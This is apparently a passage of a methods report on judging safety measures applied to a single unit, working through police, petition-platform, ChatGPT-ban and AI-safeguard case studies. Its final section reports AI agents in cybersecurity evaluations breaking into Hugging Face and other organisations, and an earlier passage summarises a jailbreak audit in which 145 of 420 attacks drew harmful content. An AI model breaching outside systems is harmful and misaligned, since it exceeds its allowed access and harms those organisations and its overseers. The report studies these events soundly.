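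Eight trials with nine comparisons had suitable data. In eight of the nine, the 95 per cent intervals from the different methods overlapped. In one trial, doctors received electronic alerts about problems missing from patients' records. The number of problems they added rose immediately, while the number in the control group did not change, and all the methods gave similar estimates. The time series also showed that the effect faded, which the usual analysis of the trial would not have shown.

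The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for single sites than it first appears. Wide intervals overlap easily, even when their estimates would lead to different decisions. The researchers obtained data for only 19 of the 89 trials they had judged potentially usable, so the eight may not be typical. More importantly, each treated group was an average over several sites, so shocks to individual clinics partly cancelled out. That cannot happen with a single clinic or police beat. Fretheim and colleagues conclude that a control group is important.

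### What review bodies accept

Organisations that review evidence disagree about whether to count a study with one pair. Cochrane EPOC's *What study designs should be included in an EPOC review* advises reviewers to exclude controlled studies with only one treated site or only one control site. EPOC is the group that covers the organisation of health services within Cochrane, an international network for reviews of health research. It recommends at least two sites on each side, because with only one "the intervention (or comparison) is completely confounded by study site", meaning that anything else peculiar to the site could equally explain the difference. The rule also applies to randomised trials.

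The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, treats a study as confounded if one of its groups consists of a single school or teacher. Such a study cannot meet the Clearinghouse's standards.

Criminologists have been more willing to accept single pairs. The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale grades evaluations of crime prevention from 1 to 5. A comparison of one treated unit with one similar control is at level 3, which counts as adequate. Welsh and Farrington set the same minimum for their Campbell Collaboration review of lighting. They excluded 16 studies that had no comparable control area, and did not accept the rest of a city as a substitute.

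In their textbooks, Cook, Campbell and Shadish describe comparing one treated area with one matched control as the minimum design that a reader can interpret. They say it rules out many rival explanations, including outside events, existing trends and changes in how people measure the outcome. The main problems that remain, they say, are differences between the areas and regression to the mean. But their argument does not answer EPOC's objection about events that affect only one of the two areas.

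The two positions are easier to reconcile for a review than for a decision. In a review of 13 pairs, the effects of a gang feud in one city and a prolific burglar in another will partly cancel out, so it makes some sense to include studies that would be unreliable alone. Errors that usually go in the same direction, as those from regression to the mean may do in these studies, do not cancel out. Averaging also doesn't help someone who has only one pair, as an AI company with one new filter might.

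Cochrane EPOC accepts an interrupted time series from a single site with no control, provided that the measure began on a clear date and there are at least three measurements before it and three after. The weekly counts from beat 144 alone would therefore qualify, even though the Kansas City study would fail as a comparison of two beats. EPOC acknowledges that researchers cannot tell from such a series whether something else happened at the same time, and beat 242 was included to check for that.

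## What more control units or more time points add

Beat 242 shows roughly what happened to gun crime in Kansas City where there were no patrols. It can't show how often gun crime in an untreated beat rises or falls sharply on its own. Counts from more untreated beats can show this, and so can a longer record of the same two beats, though the two approaches rely on different assumptions.

### Placebo tests on untreated units

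In a placebo test across units, the evaluator pretends that each untreated unit received the measure, calculates its change in the same way, and ranks the treated unit's change among theirs. If the measure did nothing and the units are otherwise alike, each is equally likely to show the largest fall. With one control, the treated unit would have the larger fall half the time, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. With eight controls it is 1/9, and reaching 1/20 takes 19 controls.

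Sherman and colleagues give counts for eight untreated beats, the control and the seven that border the treated beat. The table shows a new calculation from those counts, the logarithm of the ratio of gun crimes during the patrols to gun crimes before them.

| Beat | Change in logarithm |
|---|---|
| 144 (treated) | −0.68 |
| 141 | −0.29 |
| 142 | −0.23 |
| 242 (control) | +0.04 |
| 332 | +0.04 |
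| 213 | +0.10 |
| 143 | +0.12 |
| 331 | +0.20 |
| 214 | +0.28 |

Beat 144 has the largest fall of the nine, so the p-value is 1/9, or 0.11. A fall of 26 per cent, still slightly larger than the fall in beat 141, would have given the same p-value, because the p-value depends only on rank.

A t-test uses the distance between beat 144's change and the average change in the untreated beats. The eight untreated beats have an average change of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and beat 144's change is 0.71 below that average. The standard error for comparing one beat with the average of eight is 0.20 × √(1 + 1/8) = 0.21. The t-statistic is therefore −3.4, and the p-value with 7 degrees of freedom is about 0.01. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of ratios runs from 0.30 to 0.81.

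The two p-values differ because the t-test also assumes that the changes follow a normal distribution. Eight changes are too few to show whether a fall as large as beat 144's would happen by chance in one beat in a hundred or one in fifteen. If gang feuds occasionally double or halve the gun crime in a beat, the t-test's p-value of 0.01 is too low.

Both tests assume that gun crime varies about as much in beat 144 as in the other beats. This seems reasonable, since beat 144 had 169 gun crimes before the patrols and the others averaged 119, and larger counts vary less in percentage terms. Both also assume that the patrols did not affect the other beats. That is harder to accept because seven of the eight other beats border beat 144, and displaced gun crime may have raised their counts. Dropping those seven would leave one control, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/2. Separate counts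 for more distant beats would be more useful than further analysis of these eight.

### Tests designed for one treated unit

Alvarez and colleagues sort many of the methods for studies with one treated unit by where they get the missing information about that unit's shocks. Some methods take it from other units. These usually allow shocks to persist over time in any pattern, but they require the treated unit's shocks to resemble those of the controls, and they often require many controls. Other methods take the information from earlier periods. These allow the units to differ from one another, but they require a long record and shocks that behave the same way before and after the measure.

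#### Using the spread of the controls

Conley and Taber first calculate the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. They then calculate how far each control's change was from the model's prediction, and use the spread of these errors to estimate the error in the treated unit. To test whether the effect has a particular value, they subtract that value from the estimate and check whether the remainder would be unusual among the controls' errors. The confidence interval contains every value that passes this test.

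Their example is a scholarship that Georgia introduced in 1993 for students with good school grades. Using 41 controls (40 other states and the District of Columbia), they estimate that it raised college enrolment among 18- and 19-year-olds by 7.8 percentage points. Standard errors clustered by state give a 95 per cent interval of 5.8 to 9.7 points, while their method gives −1 to 21 points. Even this wider interval depends heavily on a few states, because each tail contains 2.5 per cent of the distribution, which is about the share of one control in 41 (2.4 per cent).

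The method is justified when the number of controls is large and, in its basic form, when every unit has the same distribution of shocks. Small units usually vary more. Alvarez and Ferman (2023), in *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, describe a correction by Ferman and Pinto, in which the variance of a unit's change is

variance = A + B ÷ number of people in the unit

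A is the variation that remains however large the unit is, and B ÷ number of people is the variation that shrinks as the unit grows. The evaluator estimates A and B from the controls and uses them to rescale the controls' errors to the size of the treated unit. A similar adjustment for the Kansas City beats, with size measured by the number of gun crimes, lowers the expected standard deviation for beat 144 from 0.20 to about 0.17.

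#### Allowing the treated unit to be more variable

The treated unit may also be more variable for reasons other than size. *Inference with a Single Treated Cluster* (Hagemann, 2020) proposes a test that allows for this. The evaluator measures how far the treated unit's change is from the controls' average change, then shrinks that distance by a set percentage. The result is significant only if the shrunken distance is still greater than the distance of every control from the average in the same direction. The percentage depends on how much more variable the treated unit might be than all but one of the controls. The test needs at least 10 controls for significance at the 10 per cent level, 15 at 5 per cent and 20 at 1 per cent, so the eight Kansas City beats are not enough.

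Lau and Li (2025), in *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*, reduced the minimum to two controls. They divide the distance between the treated unit's change and the controls' average by the standard deviation of the controls. The evaluator has to state a limit, ρ, on how many times larger the treated unit's standard deviation could be than that of any control. (Another version sets the limit for only some of the controls.) For most common significance levels, the result is significant if the distance exceeds

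√(ρ² + 1/m) × t

where m is the number of controls and t is the usual critical value with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The last two columns of the table apply this formula at the 5 per cent level.

| Controls | Smallest placebo p-value | Standard deviations needed, ρ = 1 | Standard deviations needed, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 15.6 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
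| 8 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

With two controls, a test is possible but hardly useful. A third reduces by two-thirds how far the treated unit must be from the controls for the result to be significant, and after about eight, further controls help much less. Lau and Li suggest reporting the largest ρ, the treated unit's variability relative to each control's, at which the result remains significant, so that readers can judge whether the treated unit could be that variable. Beat 144 is 3.6 standard deviations from the other beats, which is significant as long as gun crime in Beat 144 is no more than about 1.5 times as variable as in each of the others.

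Hagemann's test and Lau and Li's both require each unit's change to be approximately normal, which is justified by assuming many observations within each unit. That justification doesn't cover shocks that affect a whole beat at once, so their normality has to be assumed, as in the ordinary t-test.

### Many measurements of one pair

An evaluator who cannot find more controls may be able to measure the same pair more often. Ecologists do this to test, for instance, whether warm water from a power station harms nearby marine life. They call the comparison of one affected site with one unaffected site a *before-after-control-impact* design, or BACI.

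Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker (1986), in *Environmental Impact Assessment: "Pseudoreplication" in Time?*, proposed measuring both sites on the same dates, many times before and after the change. The difference between the sites on each date counts as one observation, and a t-test compares the average difference before with the average difference after. This provides a standard error, which four counts cannot. The test requires the differences to be roughly independent from one date to the next and to have no trend unrelated to the change.

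Koumou and Tsyawo (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units*, worked out the theory for a similar estimator that allows successive measurements to be related. They calculate a difference-in-differences for every possible pair of one earlier and one later period, then average the results. With equal weights, this is the average gap between the two units after the measure minus the average gap before it. They make three main assumptions:

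- Without the measure, the average gap would have stayed the same, apart from a discrepancy that shrinks quickly as the record gets longer.
- Any effect before the official start is limited.
- The connection between measurements weakens as the time between them grows.

The first assumption is weaker than ordinary parallel trends because the two units can diverge for a while if their differences cancel out over the whole record. The units' shocks may also be correlated with each other.

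Koumou and Tsyawo apply the method to Benin, which became a democracy around 1990, with neighbouring Togo as the only control. The two countries have a similar colonial history and share a currency. Koumou and Tsyawo estimate that Benin's economy would have been 6.4 per cent smaller on average from 1993 to 2018 if it had not democratised. But if Togo suffered a lasting setback of its own in the early 1990s, the resulting gap would look like an effect of Benin's democracy. Their test for such problems requires at least two controls, so it cannot work with only Togo.

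#### Why more months do not replace more units

A lasting shock is the main difficulty, and a simple model shows why more measurements don't remove it. Suppose that the gap between services A and B, measured in logarithms, varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.20. Suppose also that the gap may shift permanently at about the time the filter starts, for unrelated reasons, and that this shift has a standard deviation of 0.10. With n months on each side, the variance of the estimate is

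2 × 0.20² ÷ n + 0.10²

The standard error is 0.19 with three months on each side, 0.13 with twelve and 0.11 with 48. It can never fall below 0.10. An evaluator who used only the monthly variation would report a standard error of 0.04 for 48 months, less than half the true value. Measuring daily instead of monthly would reduce the reported figure further but add no information about the permanent shift.

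In ecology, Underwood (1994) recommended using several controls in *On Beyond BACI*, because any two stretches of coast can diverge naturally. A change in the gap between one affected site and one control therefore does not show that a power station caused it. With several controls, researchers can check whether the affected site changed more than the controls changed relative to one another.

Stewart-Oaten and James Bence later replied that the question concerns one particular site, so the relevant variation is in that site over time, not between sites. This is a fair point, but the record then has to be long enough to include several shifts that could be mistaken for an effect. A placebo test in time uses such a record by repeating the analysis at earlier dates without an intervention and ranking the real date among them. In Kansas City, monthly counts for both beats go back to 1989, which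 gives seven half-years before the patrols and six changes between successive half-years. Even if the change at the start of the patrols were the largest of the seven, the p-value would be 1/7. The number of months matters less than the number of separate periods of the same length as the study period.

### Building a control from many units

An evaluator with many untreated units and a long record can also construct a better control instead of choosing one. The *synthetic control* method uses a weighted average of untreated units, called donors, as the control. In an invented example, service A has two donors, C and D.

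| Harmful outputs | Two quarters before | Quarter before | Quarter after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A (filter) | 120 | 140 | 84 |
| Service C | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Service D | 160 | 200 | 210 |
| ⅔ of C + ⅓ of D | 120 | 140 | 150 |

The evaluator first looks for non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that reproduce A's past. Neither C nor D resembles A, but two-thirds of C plus one-third of D matches it in both earlier quarters. The evaluator then applies the same weights to the later quarter, which gives 150, and subtracts this from A's 84 to get an estimated effect of −66. Finally, the evaluator repeats the procedure for each donor as if it had been treated, and checks whether A's gap is unusually large by comparison. Two donors are far too few for this comparison, and two earlier quarters are too few to make the match convincing, because with enough donors some combination will fit a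 short record by chance.

A weighted average of the donors can never be higher than the highest donor, so the method fails for a unit that is worse than all the others, which is where safety measures often start.

#### Baltimore's Western district

*Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* (Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues, 2026) studied a strategy against gun violence that Baltimore introduced in its Western police district in January 2022. The district had recorded the most shootings of the city's nine. Police identified people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. A detective, an outreach worker and a local resident typically warned them in person and offered help such as counselling and job training. Police also arrested people they suspected of recent shootings.

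Kapustin and colleagues mainly used *synthetic difference-in-differences*, which combines the two methods. Their donors were 97 police posts, the small areas that make up the districts, with 28 quarters of data from before the start. They weighted the donors so that their average moved in parallel with the Western district, though not necessarily at the same level. They also gave more weight to quarters before the start in which the donors' figures resembled those after it. The estimate is an ordinary difference-in-differences with these weights.

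Over the first 18 months, an estimated 30 per cent fewer people were shot or killed than would have been without the strategy, a reduction of about 71. Plain synthetic control and ordinary difference-in-differences gave similar results. The estimates for nearby areas show no sign of displacement, though they are imprecise. The city chose the district on six years of data, so regression to the mean is less of a concern than if it had acted on one bad year.

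The weights on earlier quarters mattered more for other outcomes. For drug arrests without a violent charge, ordinary difference-in-differences estimated a fall of 56 per cent, while the weighted method estimated 16 per cent. These arrests had dropped steeply by 2020, so an average over 2015 to 2021 is a poor baseline for 2022. When Kapustin and colleagues used only 2020 and 2021 as the baseline, the ordinary method estimated a fall of 13 per cent.

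The p-value of 0.009 for shootings probably makes the result look more certain than it is. It comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, and with only one treated district it presumably resamples posts. A truce between gangs could affect every post in the district at once, and resampling posts as if they were independent would not account for this. A placebo test that compared whole districts would have seven controls, excluding a second district that adopted the strategy during the study, so its p-value could be no lower than 1/8.

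The researchers also compared Baltimore as a whole with other large cities from 2018 to 2025. The homicide rate after 2021 was 25 per cent below the estimate from 125 donor cities, with a reported placebo p-value below 0.001. Ranking 126 cities cannot give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008. The published p-values match a calculation that divides the estimated effect by the standard deviation of the placebo results and assumes a normal distribution. The same choice of method explains the difference between 0.01 and 1/9 in Kansas City.

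Plain synthetic control does not confirm the city-wide result. It estimates 4.6 fewer homicides per 100,000 residents with these donors and 1.5 fewer with a different set, compared with 13.6 fewer from the main method, and neither of the smaller estimates is significant. Kapustin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to synthetic control's need to match Baltimore's homicide level, which is plausible because the city has one of the highest homicide rates in the country. Still, the larger estimate depends on accepting their preferred method. They acknowledge that the comparison cannot separate the strategy's effect from that of other changes in the city, such as a new chief prosecutor. Several of the researchers helped Baltimore run or expand the strategy, although the first two authors did not.

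### Withdrawing and restoring the measure

All these methods are attempts to estimate what shocks the treated unit might have had. An evaluator who controls the measure can instead switch it off and on again, which makes it unlikely that a shock would be mistaken for its effect. Psychologists call this a *reversal* design.

The pause in the Kansas City patrols created an unplanned version of this design. Both rounds of patrols took place mainly in the second half of the year, so a seasonal pattern specific to beat 144 could have contributed to the apparent effect, although gun crime there had risen in the second half of 1991. Switching the patrols on and off more often, and at irregular intervals, would make such a coincidence less likely.

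The design works best when the effect of the measure disappears soon after the measure stops. If users whom the filter drove away don't return during the weeks without it, the comparison understates its effect. Ignoring the data from a period after each switch helps only with effects that fade within that period. Some measures, such as retraining staff, cannot be withdrawn. Switching off a measure that works also exposes people to harm, which may be hard to justify once there is good evidence that it works.

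### Choosing the dates by lottery

When withdrawal is impossible or unacceptable, the evaluator can still randomise the start date. The psychologist Eugene Edgington proposed tests of this kind in the 1970s for experiments on a single person. Suppose service A's company lists 20 Mondays on which it could introduce the filter and picks one at random. It collects data for some weeks before the first date and after the last. The evaluator then calculates the change in A relative to B around each of the 20 dates, as if the filter had started then. If the true date shows the largest relative fall, the p-value is 1/20.

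This p-value doesn't depend on parallel trends, a normal distribution or independent weeks. If the filter has no effect, the weekly counts would have been the same whichever date the company drew, so the true date has at most a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest fall (ignoring ties). The test would be valid without service B, but subtracting B's changes removes shared variation and makes a real effect easier to detect. The lottery also prevents the company from choosing to start the filter just after a bad week, which removes that source of regression to the mean.

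The company still has to avoid timing other changes to the start date chosen by lottery. If engineers release a retrained model on the same day as the filter, the test cannot separate their effects. A gradual effect is also hard to detect, because the largest fall may appear around a date later than the true start date.

Randomising several switches makes much smaller p-values possible. If the company randomly picks four of eight fortnights to run the filter, there are 70 possible schedules, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. A placebo test across units would need 69 controls to match that. Kansas City had patrols in two of six half-years, which allows 15 possible schedules, so the p-value could not have been below 1/15, or 0.067, even if the half-years had been chosen at random.

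A lottery over dates supports a conclusion only about that service during those weeks. It can show that the filter reduced harmful outputs at A, but measuring how much the effect varies between companies requires more treated units.

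## Evidence on single AI products and laboratories

AI companies and regulators sometimes introduce a change in one country or on one platform at a time, which gives outsiders a treated unit and something to compare it with. Three studies of deployed AI come close to this design. They examine a writing tool on a petition website, the effect of a national ChatGPT ban on programmers, and artists' reactions to two platforms' policies on AI images. These studies show how the method works with AI products, but none of them tests whether a safety measure reduced harm. The figures for actual safeguards come from developers, who mostly compare results before and after a safeguard is introduced.

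### Change.org's writing tool

In 2023, the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. It fully launched the tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada in October, and in Australia about ten weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used Australia as the control unit. New Zealand and India also received the tool later, but their petition trends had not been parallel to those in the treated countries, so the researchers used them only in a supplementary synthetic control.

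The main analysis covers 277,496 English-language petitions from the 64 weeks before the tool and the ten weeks when Australia still lacked it. It excludes the 27 weeks in between, when Change.org was testing the tool on users the researchers could not identify.

| Outcome | Estimated change (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Median length | +55 words (49 to 62) |
| Average similarity between petitions, on a scale from −1 to 1 | +0.055 (0.051 to 0.059) |
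| Share with a comment within 30 days | −1.1 percentage points (−4.1 to +1.9) |
| Share with at least 10 signatures | −4.7 percentage points (−7.7 to −1.6) |

The median petition had been 110 words long, so petitions became about 50% longer. These are effects of having access to the tool. The researchers estimate that people used it for over half of the petitions they wrote with access.

The evidence on writing style is strong, partly because the gap between the countries narrowed when Australia received the tool in late December. An unrelated shock in October could explain this pattern only if it happened to fade at the same time. A staggered release allows this second check because the control unit is eventually treated too.

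The evidence on signatures is weaker. The standard errors come from variation over time, so they do not account for a lasting shock to Australia alone. For example, Australia held a constitutional referendum on 14 October 2023. If that led Australians to sign more petitions, the tool would appear to have reduced signatures in the treated countries. Corpus and colleagues found similar results when they compared each treated country separately with Australia, but a shock in Australia would affect all three comparisons alike. The synthetic control is a better check because it also draws on New Zealand and India, and its estimates were similar.

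They also ran a placebo test with a false start date of 1 October 2022. The 64 earlier weeks contain only six separate ten-week periods, so even testing all six could not give a p-value below 1/7.

The estimated effect here also depends on the baseline. In most weeks with the tool, the estimated share of petitions with a comment was about 5 percentage points lower than in the single week before testing began, but only 1.1 points lower when compared with all 64 earlier weeks. That single week may have been unusual because it was at the end of March 2023, a month when a campaign against the Willow oil project went viral.

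The researchers also followed 4,553 people who wrote more than one petition. Second petitions did worse than first ones, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. Among people who gained access to the tool between their two petitions, the odds of a comment were 0.71 times as high the second time, and the researchers associate this larger drop with the tool. But among people who had access both times, the odds fell further, to 0.60 times. Their access didn't change, so the drop from first to second petition is a poor measure of the tool's effect.

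### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban later that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the ban to study how ChatGPT affected programmers. They followed 36,374 users of the code-sharing website GitHub in Italy and three control countries (Austria, France and Spain).

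The main comparison uses two working days before the ban, 27 and 28 March, and two after it, 3 and 4 April. The outcome is whether a user produced any output on a given day, such as saving new code. Among users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the share with output rose by 2.4 percentage points, or about 10 per cent, in Italy relative to the control countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that faulty code from ChatGPT had been reducing these less experienced users' output. More experienced users showed no overall change, but they became less likely to close issues (reports of bugs and other tasks) when the comparison covered four days on each side of the ban.

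Most of the 2.4-point difference comes from a decline in the control countries. According to the study's appendix, the share of less experienced users with output fell by 1.85 points in Austria, France and Spain, so the share in Italy rose by only about 0.5 points.

The days after the ban fell in the week before Easter. If students in the control countries started their holidays sooner than students in Italy, the estimate could be the same even if the ban had no effect. The difference would also appear mainly among less experienced users, many of whom are probably students.

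Kreitmeir and Raschky checked for trends before the ban, but only over four days. Their negative controls were creating wiki pages and making private projects public, two actions for which people do not use ChatGPT. They conclude that seasonal factors are unlikely to explain their results. But these actions are probably much rarer than saving code, so a drop caused by holidays would be harder to detect in them.

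The estimate for less experienced users is three times its standard error, but that standard error is calculated as if users were independent, a practice that Donald and Lang criticised.

Many Italians also seem to have got round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in the days after the ban, as did use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not obtain daily figures for VPN use itself. They argue that because people got round the ban, the effect of losing ChatGPT is at least as large as their estimate. This argument holds only if the estimate is otherwise sound.

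The ban was meant to protect people's privacy, but the study measures a side effect. To evaluate the protection, someone would have to measure how much the ban reduced the personal data Italians sent to OpenAI, including the data they still sent by using ChatGPT through a VPN.

### Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom

*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* examines two Chinese websites where artists post their work. Lofter launched an AI image generator on 6 March 2023. After artists protested, Lofter restricted the tool to profile pictures on 7 March and took it offline on 8 March. Graffiti Kingdom, the other site, had banned AI-generated images on 22 February.

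The study compares artists on each website with artists who joined the same website a few months earlier, after both groups had been members for the same length of time. For example, it compares artists who joined Lofter 12 months before the launch with those who joined 15 to 19 months before it. It uses the first group's figures for March 2023, the launch month, and the second group's figures for August to December 2022, when those artists had also been members for 12 months. The study has no untreated website and does not use either website as a control for the other.

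This adjusts for artists posting less as they lose interest in a website. It does not adjust for other events in spring 2023, because only the treated figures come from those months. The researchers searched for other events on the two websites and checked that five rival platforms had taken no action on AI. They also compared artists with themselves in the same months of 2022, which adjusts for seasonal changes. Upload figures from one of the five rivals would have provided an actual control unit.

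In the analysis that models the number of works directly, uploads to Lofter fell by 23 per cent in the first month and by about 45 per cent in each of the next two. Uploads to Graffiti Kingdom rose by an estimated 19 per cent in the first month and 13 per cent in the second, then fell by 7 per cent in the third, but only the first month's estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level. The standard errors again treat individuals, in this case the 140,061 artists in the Lofter sample, as independent.

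Uploads to Lofter were still lower six months later. Artists may have permanently lost trust in the website, but a lasting decline for some unrelated reason would look the same. Because the data are monthly, they cannot separate the effect of the launch from the effects of the restriction, the withdrawal and the two public apologies that followed within ten days.

The researchers call the two cases independent, but the policies came only 12 days apart, and artists who used several platforms cut their activity on Lofter the most. If some of them moved to Graffiti Kingdom, Lofter's tool caused part of the rise there.

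Graffiti Kingdom's ban is the closest of these cases to a safeguard, because it was meant to keep out AI content. But the study measures how much artists posted and does not estimate how many AI images got past the ban.

### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65 to 80 per cent less common.

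OpenAI measured the change in three ways. It estimated the rate of unsatisfactory responses in real conversations, relative to the August version of GPT-5. It ran both versions on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations and scored the results automatically. It also had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 responses, comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. The middle column below shows OpenAI's pass rates converted into reductions in the failure rate.

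| Fall in unsatisfactory responses | Real conversations | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the AI | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The headline range of 65 to 80 per cent comes from the real conversations, with no control group. OpenAI wrote the standards, detected the relevant conversations and produced the estimates. It warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures. About 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a detector that finds most of them will also produce some false alarms.

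A change in the detector could lower the measured failure rate even if the model did not improve. If a detector flags 1,000 conversations and the model handles 100 of them badly, the failure rate is 10 per cent. If a broader detector also flags another 1,000 harmless conversations, the rate falls to 5 per cent with the same 100 failures. OpenAI does not report a change in its detector between August and October, but it says that its definitions and methods are still developing.

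At about the same time, the company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* had announced a plan to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Redirecting conversations can lower ChatGPT's overall failure rate even if no model improves, and it can change which conversations the default model receives.

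The automated test avoids these problems because both versions answer the same prompts. But according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models fell short. This favours a new model even if it is no better. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 20 of 100 prompts, but only 10 of those failures are on the same prompts. On a test made of the old model's 20 failures, the old model scores zero and the new one scores 50 per cent.

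This is regression to the mean among prompts instead of products or police beats. OpenAI's test is less extreme, since the August version already passed 27 per cent of the mental health cases. Still, responses on mental health and emotional reliance improved more on the test than in real conversations, as this kind of selection would produce. The difference may also arise because difficult prompts leave more room to improve.

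The clinicians came from outside the company's technical staff, but their ratings use a different baseline from the 65 per cent figure, so they neither confirm nor contradict it. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71 to 77 per cent of responses. Random disagreement tends to hide differences between models, so the true improvement over GPT-4o may be larger than the measured 39 to 52 per cent. OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response. If they did, that knowledge could have inflated the measured improvement.

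Together, the three measures are good evidence that the new model followed OpenAI's guidelines more often. They are much weaker evidence that fewer people came to harm, because they cover only the model's responses. A better response to someone in crisis may well help them, but better writing did not bring better results on Change.org. People rated petitions written with access to the tool as better written and more persuasive, yet those petitions did not gain more support. Good writing had predicted a petition's success before the tool was introduced, and that relationship weakened or reversed afterwards.

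#### The update of May 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training and a new safeguard for cases where danger becomes clear only gradually. The safeguard is a set of short notes on earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can use when a serious risk arises. OpenAI reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, it reports improvements of 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and 52 per cent for harm to others.

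All these figures come from OpenAI's internal tests on conversations that imitate high-risk situations. OpenAI gives no starting rates, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. A 50 per cent improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40 to 60 per cent of cases, which would cut unsafe responses by a third, or from 60 to 90 per cent, which would cut them by three-quarters.

OpenAI also reports "no meaningful user preference" between ordinary responses with and without the notes. This comparison isolates the safeguard because only the notes differ. But OpenAI does not publish the number of comparisons or a margin of error, so readers cannot tell how large a loss of quality the test could have missed.

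### When the model changes along with the safeguard

A developer that adds a filter often releases a new model at about the same time, so the effects of the two can be hard to separate, even when two versions of a product are compared on the same day. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to get four AI products to produce harmful content covered by a Canadian bill. Of their 420 multi-message attempts in English and French, 145 succeeded.

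For three of the products, the researchers tested both the public app and the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. The API usually has fewer protections, so the difference in attack success should show what the app's protections add. Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 62 per cent of the time through the API and 38 per cent through the app. With about 60 attempts on each, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance if the attempts are independent.

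But the app did not use the model that the researchers had tested through the API. It mostly used a smaller one, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5.

| Successful attacks | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 62% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.3-mini, sometimes GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 38% |

The two results differ in both protections and model, so Steel and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell which explains the gap. Testing the app's models through the API would supply one of the missing combinations of model and protections. The app's protections would explain the gap if attacks there also succeeded 62 per cent of the time, and the models would explain it if only 38 per cent succeeded.

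The same table describes a safety update over time, with "before" in one corner and "after" in the opposite corner. A second company's product does not fill the missing cells, because it has its own models and release dates.

Products also differ in their users. In Italy, the ban seemed to help less experienced programmers and slightly hinder experienced ones. On Lofter, popular artists and those who disliked AI reduced their activity the most. If one chat service has mainly students and another mainly professional programmers, a school holiday or a new competitor can affect the two services differently even when their earlier counts match.

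Publicity also changes how much harm people report. Suppose a filter reduces harmful outputs by 30 per cent, but news coverage of it leads users to report 15 per cent of the remaining harmful outputs, up from 10 per cent before. The number of reports rises by 5 per cent, because 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. The control unit corrects for this only if its users' reporting rate rises by the same proportion, and publicity about one company's filter is unlikely to have that effect on another company's users.

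### The laboratory pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

Both laboratories then stopped some of their work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to release. Its September post *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

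It is tempting to compare incidents at one laboratory with incidents at the other. But both adopted measures within weeks of each other, so neither shows what would have happened without one. Leaving aside shocks, the difference-in-differences is

effect at OpenAI − effect at Anthropic

If OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures each prevented three incidents, comparing the two laboratories gives an estimated effect of zero. If OpenAI's prevented three and Anthropic's prevented five, OpenAI's measures seem to have caused two incidents.

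Both laboratories also acted after unusually bad periods, so some improvement was likely anyway. There were so few serious incidents that even a fall to zero might not be statistically significant.

The share of incidents detected was also changing. Suppose a laboratory notices a quarter of its incidents before it improves its monitoring and half afterwards. If the true number of incidents falls from eight to four, the laboratory records two in both periods, and its counts don't reflect the fall.

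Delays in disclosure make the timing of incidents uncertain. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed breaches from evaluations that went back to April. An evaluator who counts incidents by disclosure date puts them all in July. Counting by the date they happened is better, but the most recent months will look safer than they were because some incidents from those months are still undiscovered or undisclosed.

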